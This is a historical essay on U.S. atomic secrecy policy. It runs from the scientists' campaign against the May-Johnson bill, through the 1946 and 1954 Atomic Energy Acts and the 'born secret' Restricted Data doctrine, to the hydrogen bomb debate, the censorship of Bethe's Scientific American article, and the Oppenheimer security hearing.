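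May's committee held hearings on 9 October and again on the 18th, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist who had worked with Fermi, testified against the bill. *Atomic Energy*, a dispatch from the next day in Papers Past, described a vigorous attack on the bill by scientists who had helped develop the bomb. After many protests, the committee began revising the text. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945) reported a revised bill, with dissenting views attached, but the House never passed it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is wrong to say that the bill "sailed through the House".

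By 31 October, representatives of every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Its chairman, William Higinbotham, was 35 and worked seventy hours a week. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November were 35 or older. In June, scientists in the Chicago group had written a secret report for one Cabinet member. In December the group began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine for the public, with Rabinowitch as editor.

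### What had changed since July

In July the protesters could reach the President only through the Army, but by October they could appeal to any member of Congress. The May-Johnson bill needed votes in both chambers, so a few sympathetic legislators could delay it and give the scientists more time to persuade others. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a parliamentary maneuver to hold it up in the Senate.

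Hiroshima had also made atomic physicists famous, and the Smyth Report had given newspapers the vocabulary to quote them. In July, officials could answer that the scientists knew nothing about military plans or Japanese politics, but now the subject was a law for atomic energy, on which they could speak with authority. With the war over, they were free to leave, as Oppenheimer did that autumn when he resigned from Los Alamos to return to teaching. A government that wanted better reactors or bombs would therefore have to offer terms that physicists would accept.

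Other factors also helped defeat the bill. The War Department had sent it to Congress without clearance from the Bureau of the Budget or other departments, which made legislators suspicious. Vandenberg and Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, also wanted new committees to handle atomic energy. Vandenberg's proposal for a joint House-Senate committee failed, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired and which gave scientists a forum outside the military committees.

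### Scientists before the Senate

The new committee began hearing witnesses in late November, and the scientists used the hearings to attack wartime compartmentalization as well as the bill. Szilard testified in December that he and his colleagues had at first followed the rules because they did not realize the damage the rules were doing, but later broke them on purpose. He said men from other sites came to his office, told him things he was not supposed to know, and asked only that he not identify them to the Army.

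Szilard gave the example of an Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium by liquid thermal diffusion. An Army representative had told the senators that the plant had shortened the war by a week. Szilard said that it was based on a Navy pilot plant, and that Oppenheimer had recommended it only after at least two scientists deliberately broke the rules to pass on information. Officials then formally requested the information, which Oppenheimer's laboratory already had. Ross Gunn, a scientist at the Naval Research Laboratory, supported part of this account, testifying that the Manhattan Project had shown no interest in the Navy's process until June 1944, although Groves had known about the pilot plant since December 1942.

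Szilard testified that he thought the Army was, if anything, easier to deal with than the civilian agency that had first imposed compartmentalization. The Army feared only Congress, he said, while the civilian agency feared both Congress and the Army. By this reasoning, putting civilians in charge would not in itself loosen the secrecy rules, and might tighten them if the civilians had to prove to the military that they could keep secrets.

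Some of the evidence against compartmentalization was weaker. Urey told the senators that the Oak Ridge staff learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction, which Feynman went there to explain, only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites a 1988 communication from J. M. Googin, who said that the staff had already designed the equipment with the risk in mind and later measurements showed the original design would have been safe. Googin's account suggests the danger may have been smaller than the senators were told, though Feynman's account contradicts it.

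### McMahon's bill

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December, the last day of these hearings. It proposed a full-time civilian commission and tried to separate "basic scientific information", which would circulate freely, from "related technical information", which the commission could restrict. Basic information included theory and all results that scientists could achieve, but not the processes for achieving them. A physicist could therefore publish how readily a material absorbed neutrons, while a method for manufacturing that material might stay secret.

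Groves objected that the McMahon bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. He also opposed full-time commissioners, because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time position. By then Truman had withdrawn his support from the May-Johnson bill. In a letter of 2 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946), he told McMahon that the commission should consist "exclusively of civilians". He explained that he had studied the subject further since October, using technical information and public opinion from the hearings. The letter is the best evidence that the campaign changed the President's position, though he did not credit the scientists by name.

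### From dissemination to control

The section on information was vulnerable even before the spy scandal. At a hearing in January 1946, W. H. Davis warned that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". A researcher who published an experimental result might have to explain the technique, and a clever reader might work out the technique from the result. The scientists' preferred rule therefore depended on a distinction that experts could not easily define.

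The scientists had also weakened their own case. Johnson, who sat on McMahon's committee, said that month that every physicist he could recall had called it impossible to separate the military uses of atomic energy from the peaceful ones. A power reactor makes plutonium, so a country that builds one is much of the way to a weapon. Scientists made this point because it supported international control of atomic energy, but it also gave Congress a reason to restrict information about reactors as tightly as information about bombs.

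In February news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that exposed it. Press reports collected in *Canada espionage case* (1946) show how quickly people connected the affair with the bill. Unnamed Army sources warned that top-secret information was "constantly slipping out" and that no adequate law protected it. The columnist Drew Pearson said the ring had given the Soviet Union atomic secrets. Officials in Ottawa denied that atomic information was involved, but they were proved wrong when Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on atomic research in Canada, soon confessed to passing information to Soviet agents.

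Members of Congress already feared that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information, and the spy news reinforced that fear. Over the following months, the senators abandoned the distinction between basic and technical information. McMahon's section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information", which placed almost everything about atomic energy in the new category of Restricted Data. Drueding writes that opponents of a more open law portrayed scientists who disagreed with the changes as potential spies.

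Scientists lobbied until the final vote. In July, Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, and George Valley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went to Washington to press for complete civilian control. After the bill passed, Furry said it gave "only the appearance of civilian control", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic*. He objected to the bill's military liaison board, its extremely strict security rules, and a provision letting the armed forces make atomic weapons with the President's approval. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

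### Civilian control with stricter secrecy

Furry was too pessimistic about civilian control. The new Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members were all civilians, ran both weapons production and peaceful research. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the commission also kept almost the entire nuclear stockpile in its own custody while Truman was President. The armed forces took custody of nearly all the weapons only from the Eisenhower administration onward. Without the campaign, a military officer could have headed the organization from the start.

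He was right about security. The scientists had objected to a ten-year prison penalty, but last-minute changes to the Act added much heavier punishments, including death in some cases where the offender intended to injure the United States. The May-Johnson bill would have left the security rules largely to the commission, which could later have relaxed them. Under the Act, the commission could still declassify particular data, but only Congress could change the definition of what was secret.

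The scientists might not have gained more freedom by accepting the May-Johnson bill. The spy scandal would have broken anyway, and a commission that included military officers could have responded with very strict rules of its own. The scientists' campaign succeeded where they could offer Congress a clear alternative, a civilian board instead of one that could include generals. They never found an equally clear way to separate the science they wanted to publish from the technology Congress wanted to keep secret.

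## How the born-secret rule works, from the 1946 Act onward

Under the doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified", Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who produced it has never worked for the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 does not require an official to declare it secret.

### The definition

The 1946 definition of Restricted Data begins with the words "all data concerning" and then names three subjects:

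- "The manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" covers how to build a bomb and how armed forces would use one.
- "The production of fissionable material" covers the methods of making uranium-235 and plutonium. Groves had told the Senate in November 1945 that obtaining these materials was a harder task than building the bomb.
- "The use of fissionable material in the production of power" covers reactors, including those that only generate electricity.

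The definition excludes data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

The definition is broad mainly because of its opening words. "All data" includes theories and measurements, whoever produced them, and "concerning" sets no minimum for how closely a fact must relate to a weapon. A measurement of how readily uranium absorbs neutrons concerns all three subjects. The three clauses apply whether or not publication would do harm. Officials weigh harm only when they consider an exception, so a harmless fact stays secret until they review it. The Act never calls Restricted Data "classified", but it describes how to declassify it, and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* infers from this that the data is classified.

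Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept most of the definition. It added the "design" of weapons and changed "power" to "energy". It also changed "fissionable material" to "special nuclear material", mainly to cover fusion fuels such as tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Department of Energy has administered the rules since 1977.

### How other secrets differ

Most other American secrets depend on an executive order, a directive from the President to the agencies. An authorized official must decide that particular information needs protection, and someone must then mark it. The order normally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a private engineer designs a better missile without government money or data, the order doesn't make the design secret. Patents are a partial exception, because a 1917 statute let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain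 private inventions secret. Ordinary secrets can also have an expiry date, while Restricted Data never becomes public automatically.

In 1946 the born-secret rule hardly affected private citizens. The government controlled every stage of atomic energy, from mining uranium to building weapons, and owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country. Almost every new fact about the subject came from a government laboratory that would have kept it secret anyway. The rule began to affect outsiders once private companies took up nuclear research.

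### Declassification by category

In November 1945, Groves asked a committee of seven scientists under Tolman, including Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Urey, for a declassification policy. According to Quist, they reported that hiding scientific information could not make the country safer in the long run. They granted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would "weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

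The Tolman Committee sorted the project's research into topics the government could release at once, topics it might release, and topics it should keep secret. Truman approved the policy, and the Army turned the list into a declassification guide in March 1946. Reviewers compared each document with the guide instead of judging the danger of every sentence from scratch. Each reviewer received only the guides for his own field, following the wartime habit of compartmentalization.

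At first the Army released only what the guide specifically listed as unclassified. After several scientists complained to Nichols that the guide was meant as broad guidance, the Army gave weight to the reviewers' judgment. The project declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. The following year some 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 documents for the new commission and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them.

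These numbers show that the commission released some data. But the Act's test for release was strict, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The commission's second director of classification found it hard to conclude that releasing a given item would have no adverse effect.

### What changed in 1954

By 1954 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Neither was possible if reactor designs stayed secret. In the 1954 Act, Congress kept the born-secret rule but made it easier to release information. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the sections that follow it, officials may declassify data if they can publish it "without undue risk", and must continuously review what is still secret. The new test lets them accept a small risk in return for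 a benefit. The Act also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading nuclear information.

The commission also widened access to Restricted Data. Since 1946 the law had required a clearance for anyone who received it. The commission now divided clearances into two kinds, "Q" for all levels of secrecy and "L" for the lowest, Confidential. In April 1955 it began to issue permits that gave companies access for civilian business. Until then, outsiders had generally needed a role in defense work to get access.

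Military officers needed to know how to store and use nuclear weapons, but many had only military clearances. In 1948 the commission created a special class of Restricted Data for them. The 1954 Act let the commission and the Department of Defense jointly remove information on the military use of weapons from the Restricted Data category. Officials later named this information Formerly Restricted Data. The name is misleading, because the information is still classified and the limits on sharing it with other countries still apply. If the two agencies disagree about publishing such information, the President decides. Since 2013 the two agencies have also been able to move weapon design information back into Restricted Data.

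### The current regulations

The government published no general regulations on classifying Restricted Data until 1998. Under the current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, officials should normally treat basic science, fusion that confines hot fuel with magnets, and civilian power reactors as open. The exemption for civilian power does not cover uranium enrichment. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear materials are normally secret.

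Officials must also consider whether a fact is so widely known that classifying it would make the system less credible, whether it would help terrorists or foreign weapons programs, and whether publication would benefit public discussion. If they have significant doubt, they must not classify the information. They may not classify it to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

These protections do not fit easily with the statute. If a fact becomes Restricted Data automatically, an official can decide only whether it meets the definition and whether to release it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* therefore questions whether the Act allows officials to leave something unclassified merely because they have doubts. The regulations are meant to solve this by presuming that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of the Office of Classification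 has examined it.

The regulations are also easier to change than the Act. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) announced that the regulations would expire after five years unless the department extended them. The change was due to take effect on 13 July unless serious objections led the department to withdraw it. If the regulations expired, the Act's broad definition would remain without the published limits on how officials apply it.

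### Neither confirm nor deny

Restricted Data stays classified under American law even after a newspaper or a foreign government publishes it. As early as March 1947, the commission told its staff that releases abroad could not by themselves justify declassifying certain topics. Under the current rules, officials consider declassification if a leak is authoritative or credible enough, but they do not have to grant it.

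People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that public information is classified, say whether it is accurate, or add to it. The rule applies even if they only suspect that the information is Restricted Data. It is meant to stop readers from learning from selective denials. If a weapons designer corrected every false claim about the bomb and kept quiet about the true ones, readers could work out which claims were true.

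This protects the secrets, but it also keeps the best-informed people out of the public debate. A cleared physicist cannot explain what is wrong with a badly mistaken article about a weapon, nor can she reassure a writer whose article is accurate but harmless. She must also submit her own essays for review if they contain material that might be classified, even if that material has already been published.

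### Penalties and injunctions

The main offenses appear in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

| Who | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Anyone | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
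| Anyone | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Present or former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff | Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

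Congress removed the death penalty in 1969. In 1990, according to the U.S. Code, it also removed a safeguard that required the Attorney General's express direction before prosecutors could bring charges for the more serious offenses.

If officials believe that someone is "about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it before it happens, under a separate section of the U.S. Code. An order that forbids publication in this way is a prior restraint. The Act itself gives the government this power for Restricted Data. For ordinary national security information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Violations* refers instead to the sanctions in the executive order.

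### A physicist without a clearance

Suppose a university physicist has never held a clearance, worked for the government or taken its money. She combines results from published papers on how matter behaves at very high pressure and works out something useful for designing a nuclear weapon. Because her result concerns weapon design, on a literal reading of the Act it is Restricted Data as soon as she finishes the calculation. Every paper she used was public, but under the regulations unclassified facts can become classified in combination.

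Her calculation was not a crime, because the Act does not forbid anyone to produce Restricted Data. It is less clear whether she may keep the result. Only authorized people may have access to such data, and she is not one of them, so *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* acknowledges that an inventor might not be allowed to possess her own discovery. Yet the offense of acquiring Restricted Data requires an intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If she leaves her notes in a drawer, none of the main penalties clearly applies. The government could ask for the notes, but she would still remember what she found.

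If she shows the result to a colleague, she communicates Restricted Data to someone without authorization. The $12,500 fine does not apply to her because it covers only people who work or have worked with the government. A prosecutor would have to charge her with one of the more serious offenses and prove that she intended harm or had reason to believe that someone would use the data to cause harm or help another country. That would be difficult if she had told one trusted colleague to check her arithmetic. She also cannot ask a friend at a weapons laboratory whether the result is secret and expect an answer, because the friend is not allowed to give one.

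A scientist who derives a result from published papers takes the greatest legal risk when she publishes it. Foreign scientists read journals, so a prosecutor could argue that she had reason to expect a foreign government to benefit. She could reply that anyone could have derived the result from the same papers and that she thought it harmless. Under the regulations, anyone who produces material that might contain Restricted Data must have the Department of Energy review it before release. But the penalty they mention for skipping this review is an administrative sanction, such as a reprimand or dismissal, which has little effect on someone who doesn't work for the government.

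It is also unclear when her result would become secret in practice. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not reveal the information. On the strict born-secret view, her result was already secret and the signature confirms it. A court might instead decide that she had no fair warning before the Secretary signed. The government has gone to court against an unwilling private party only once, in the *Progressive* case of 1979, which ended without a final ruling on such questions.

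### Companies that complied

Most of the companies that came into conflict with the rule already had some connection with the government. In the 1960s four firms held commission permits for private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. A centrifuge plant can be small and hard to detect, so a cheap design would have helped a country that wanted a secret bomb program. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that in the mid or late 1960s the commission asked the firms to stop, and they did.

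KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to produce energy by compressing small pellets of fusion fuel with lasers. The physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, and in the early 1970s the commission regarded the work as Restricted Data even though KMS was paying for it. The company continued its research under an agreement in which it accepted the commission's secrecy rules. It was hard to say how independent the company's ideas were of government research, because its leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had been a consultant to the commission and had seen classified research.

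The most recent known case also involved lasers. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified some privately generated information about SILEX, an Australian company's process for separating isotopes with lasers. This was the first use of the power under the 1998 regulations. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) that the government had not used it since.

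The department had already relaxed the born-secret rule for new enrichment methods. Researchers could work openly until a method showed "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of nuclear material, at which point it became secret. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly describes such information as classified in "adolescence" instead of at birth. This rule is more workable for inventors because they can at least begin their research without breaking the law.

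All these companies had reasons to cooperate, because they needed permits, nuclear materials, government customers or permission to build a plant. Their compliance shows that the government could use the doctrine to control a nuclear business, but it is weak evidence that the doctrine could silence a lone physicist who wanted nothing from the government.

### The case for the rule

The main argument for the doctrine is that a dangerous fact is equally dangerous whoever discovers it. A cheap way of enriching uranium would help a foreign bomb program just as much if it came from a startup as from Oak Ridge, but an ordinary executive order would normally protect only the Oak Ridge version. The Department of Energy's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains that nuclear weapons seemed uniquely destructive, so slowing their spread required extraordinary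 measures. Supporters add that a discovery might be important enough to need protection before an official has time to study it.

The government's own mistakes give this argument some support. Between 1955 and 1978 it declassified a lot of information to promote nuclear power, and some of it later proved more useful to foreign weapons programs than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to officials' concern. By the usual reading of the law, they could not make declassified data secret again, so in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some of it as unclassified but controlled information. But the government had released this information itself, so these cases are better evidence for careful declassification than for controlling private discoveries.

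Making information secret automatically probably adds less protection than its supporters suggest. Officials cannot stop publication of a result they have never heard of, and once they hear of it, they could classify it by an ordinary decision. More importantly, the doctrine gives officials power over information that the government does not own. Congress could have granted that power for a short list of dangerous technologies and required a decision in each case.

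### The case against it

One of the first critics was James Newman, a lawyer who had helped write the Act as counsel to McMahon's committee. In *The Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), Newman and his co-author Byron Miller wrote that the section on information revealed "atavistic depths". They compared the country to a tribe that owns an image of the god of war and is terrified that someone will steal or copy it. The tribe builds a temple and forbids the attendants to look at the whole image or speak of what they have seen. The comparison identifies a real weakness in the law, which treats knowledge as an object the country can keep, although physicists elsewhere can discover the same facts. But it is unfair to officials, who had good reason to fear Soviet spies.

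Another objection is that the rule is vague. People can't obey it if they can't tell what it covers, and "all data concerning" nuclear weapons could include much of a physics textbook. The detailed guides that officials use would make the boundary clearer, but many are classified, and even the unclassified ones go only to people who need to know their contents, so an outsider has to guess. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a government contractor, said that the words "born classified" gave officials like him "unanswerable authority".

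The free-speech objection is that the government can forbid a citizen to publish ideas she developed without its help. Aftergood calls the policy "constitutionally questionable". The First Amendment makes prior restraints especially hard to justify, and a judge deciding whether to allow one would have to rely heavily on secret evidence from the agency that wants it. A defender can reply that publishing a working bomb design might do damage that no later punishment could undo. This reply is strong for a complete design, but the definition also covers facts that would bring a foreign program only slightly closer to a weapon.

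The rule can also harm science, because researchers avoid subjects in which they might lose the right to publish. In August 1946, weeks after Truman signed the Act, the project's four senior declassification reviewers wrote to Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country. They underestimated how long secrecy could last in weapon design, where the government has kept many details out of official publications for decades. They were closer to the truth about other fields. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified most of the secret research on inertial confinement fusion, which KMS had studied under the commission's rules twenty years earlier.

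## The hydrogen bomb debate and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949–1954

The Atomic Energy Act restricted what scientists could publish, but it also gave them a formal role in government by creating the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Conant, Fermi, Rabi and Seaborg. In October 1949 the commission asked the committee whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

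A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of a fission bomb to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 and called the weapon "the Super". The idea became urgent after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1965, the Army had guessed 1960, and the Air Force had forecast 1952. On 5 October Strauss urged his fellow commissioners to go ahead with the Super.

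### The secret advice

Eight members of the committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, while Seaborg was in Europe. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, other senior officers, a State Department official, the commission's intelligence staff, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber. The public did not know that the government was considering the question.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, within five years. Once designers could ignite the bomb's deuterium fuel, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more. The committee expected a bomb that an aircraft could carry to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. Its members recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and supported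 the "booster", a fission bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel, but none of them would endorse a high-priority program for the Super.

The members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed a majority annex saying that it should never be produced, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspections.

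The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. The statement could name deuterium as the bomb's main source of energy and describe the destruction it would cause, without explaining how to ignite it.

The five commissioners disagreed about whether to build the bomb. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building it for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union through secret diplomatic channels and build the bomb if that failed. But in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), their memorandum to Truman that November, all five agreed that public discussion was inescapable and desirable. They said the general principles were so well known that discussing them would give away no secrets. Smyth added that the decision "either way cannot and should not be secret".

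By then, a senator had revealed on a television program about secrecy that such a weapon might be possible. Truman announced his decision to develop the bomb on 31 January 1950, although *To the Grave*, Roebke's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, says that he approved its development under an order of absolute secrecy. The announcement, as printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1950), said that he had directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". The government did not declassify most of the committee's report until 1974.

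### The order to keep quiet

Truman's announcement set off the public debate the commissioners had expected. On 26 February, Bethe, Szilard and two other scientists discussed the bomb on national radio. According to the transcript in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), the physicist Frederick Seitz said everyone must know by now that the bomb was made of heavy hydrogen. Bethe said it would probably take several years to build, and one bomb could destroy New York. Szilard had calculated that exploding 500 tons of heavy hydrogen could kill everyone on Earth if the bombs were designed to spread long-lived radioactive dust.

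On 15 March, the Federation of American Scientists and ten other national organizations, including the League of Women Voters, published an open letter to Truman. They asked him to appoint a commission that would explain the possible policies on weapons of mass destruction and the consequences of each, so that the public could form an opinion.

The day before, the Atomic Energy Commission had telegraphed its laboratories and contractors, ordering their scientists and consultants to say nothing about thermonuclear reactions or weapons, even if the information was unclassified. Many scientists were angry, and three days later the commission sent a milder telegram that allowed some unclassified discussion of the reactions but still banned any discussion of the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists recounted in May that one reporter had summarized the first telegram as "keep your trap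 shut" and that Dean said the second added "please". The commission made a similar appeal to people who had left the atomic program, according to the Gisborne Herald's *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb* (1950).

At a press conference on 29 March, officials explained that if someone connected with the project repeated a published fact, listeners might infer what the commission was working on. The rule against confirming or denying published Restricted Data rests on the same reasoning, which has some force. A foreign reader could learn something if several Los Alamos physicists suddenly began to stress the same step in a textbook reaction. But when a reporter asked whether the commission had power over unclassified information, Pike, then its acting chairman, replied, "I would suppose not." Still, the commission paid for the laboratories and decided who kept a clearance, so its scientists had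 good reason to obey.

### The burning of Scientific American

Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for the April 1950 issue of *Scientific American*, the second in a series of four. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950), the version the *Bulletin* printed the same month, he set out to correct technical misconceptions and discuss the moral and political questions. He wanted the country to reconsider Truman's decision. Before publication he sent the draft to about sixty colleagues, including Smyth, who was away from Washington and did not see it in time.

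On 15 March, when the issue was already on the press, the commission asked the magazine not to publish the article. The historian Alfred McCoy writes in Scientific American that the editor, Gerard Piel, asked for specific objections. Officials replied that any details could compromise national security. After a private meeting, they let the article run with "ritual deletions". The cuts removed statements about the use of heavy hydrogen in the bomb and a guess at how long the project might take, but left in Bethe's political argument.

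On 20 March, a commission agent named Alvin Ryan supervised the burning of the 3,000 copies already printed and the melting of the printing plates. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* says the government raided the magazine's offices, but McCoy describes a negotiation in which Donald Miller, one of Piel's partners, suggested burning the copies because someone could piece shredded ones back together. Piel then told *The New York Times* about the affair because he feared that someone at the commission would leak it to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials of Communist sympathies, and that this would ruin the magazine. The story ran on the front page on 1 April.

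Piel said that some of the deleted material had already been published, according to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). The evidence supports him. Seitz and Bethe had covered both of the censored subjects on the radio in February. The General Advisory Committee had proposed announcing the role of deuterium, and the commissioners had told Truman that discussing the general principles would reveal no secrets. Robert Bacher, a physicist and former commissioner, repeated some of the deleted statements in a speech on 27 March, with the commission's approval.

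Bethe accepted some secrecy about the hydrogen bomb, and in 1979 he gave the government an affidavit in its case against *The Progressive*. Bacher identified a more serious gap in public knowledge than the passages cut from Bethe's article. A reactor can use its neutrons to make either plutonium or tritium, and the Super was expected to need tritium. Each hydrogen bomb might therefore mean giving up several atomic bombs. Citizens could not judge whether this was worthwhile, because the government kept secret both how many atomic bombs would be given up for each hydrogen bomb and how many it had.

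### The case for secrecy

Supporters of the restrictions could point to two recent shocks. The Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb sooner than most American forecasts had predicted, and British police arrested Fuchs two days after Truman's announcement. TIME's *A Matter of Energy* pointed out that Fuchs had been passing information to the Soviet Union while American scientists were studying the superbomb. In March the House passed a bill to increase the penalties for misusing defense secrets.

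Bethe himself made a good argument for silence during a radio broadcast. He had opposed public discussion before Truman's decision because it told the Soviet Union that Americans thought the hydrogen bomb feasible and were building it, which "more or less" forced the Soviets to do the same. He changed his mind after the announcement because the Soviets already had that information, and he feared that without a debate the military would build its plans around the hydrogen bomb, as it had with the atomic bomb.

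The Fuchs case was a good reason to protect design work and be careful about clearances, but not to stop scientists from discussing published facts. The commissioners had told Truman that the Soviets were already familiar with the ideas behind the Super. In February 1950 there was no working design to protect, since nobody had yet "conceived definitely", in Bethe's words, how to make the bomb.

### A seat at the table

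Szilard's July 1945 petition never reached Truman, but the scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb reached him in November 1949, more than two months before he decided. Three of the five Atomic Energy commissioners agreed with its main recommendation. The advisers had also questioned military leaders and diplomats, which the Chicago scientists could not do. Truman still rejected the committee's advice, so access to the President was not enough.

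While the question was still open, the advisers could not take their case to the public as scientists had done with the May-Johnson bill. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) calls the debate of these months "fierce but largely secret" and reports that many scientists complained about it afterwards. Supporters of the bomb also had to argue in secret, but they had a powerful ally in McMahon, who now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and was preparing to act. Some of the committee's members had come back from Berkeley and Los Alamos eager for an immediate program.

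An open debate might well have produced the same decision. Dean had warned that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and alarm Western Europe, and many Americans would probably have found this convincing so soon after the Soviet test. The majority annex had expressed doubt that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but they tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953.

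### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. He had left the General Advisory Committee the year before but still had access to secrets as a consultant. Nichols, the officer who had forwarded the Szilard petition to Groves, was now the commission's general manager and signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and a false story he had told security officers in 1943. The letter also said that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

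A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, the lawyer presenting the case against Oppenheimer, questioned him about the annex he had signed in 1949. In the testimony quoted in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commissioners its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". Robb then quoted the annex's statement that a super bomb "should never be produced" and asked whether it opposed only a crash program. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer answered. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

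Robb could make Oppenheimer look inconsistent partly because Oppenheimer had changed his mind several times. Galison and Bernstein show that he supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again, with some doubts, from 1947 until the Soviet test. Fermi changed his position about as often. Such changes were ordinary for an adviser, since the technical prospects and the international situation kept changing, but in a security hearing they could look like evidence of a hidden motive. Secrecy also made it harder for Oppenheimer to defend himself, because his lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when the board discussed classified matters.

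The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commission upheld the decision four to one, with Smyth dissenting, and declared him a security risk. His contract as a consultant was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have ended his access by doing nothing.

The commission's majority said it had relied on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the hydrogen bomb. This claim has some support, because Fermi and Rabi had condemned the bomb in even stronger moral terms and neither lost his clearance. Rabi also succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. But the government had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations when Groves cleared him in 1943, and the commission had kept him on in 1947. His advice on the hydrogen bomb was one of the main things that had changed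 since then, and it had made him powerful enemies, including Strauss, who was chairman of the commission by 1954. His opposition to the bomb was probably not enough by itself for him to lose his clearance, but the commission might never have reopened his case without it.

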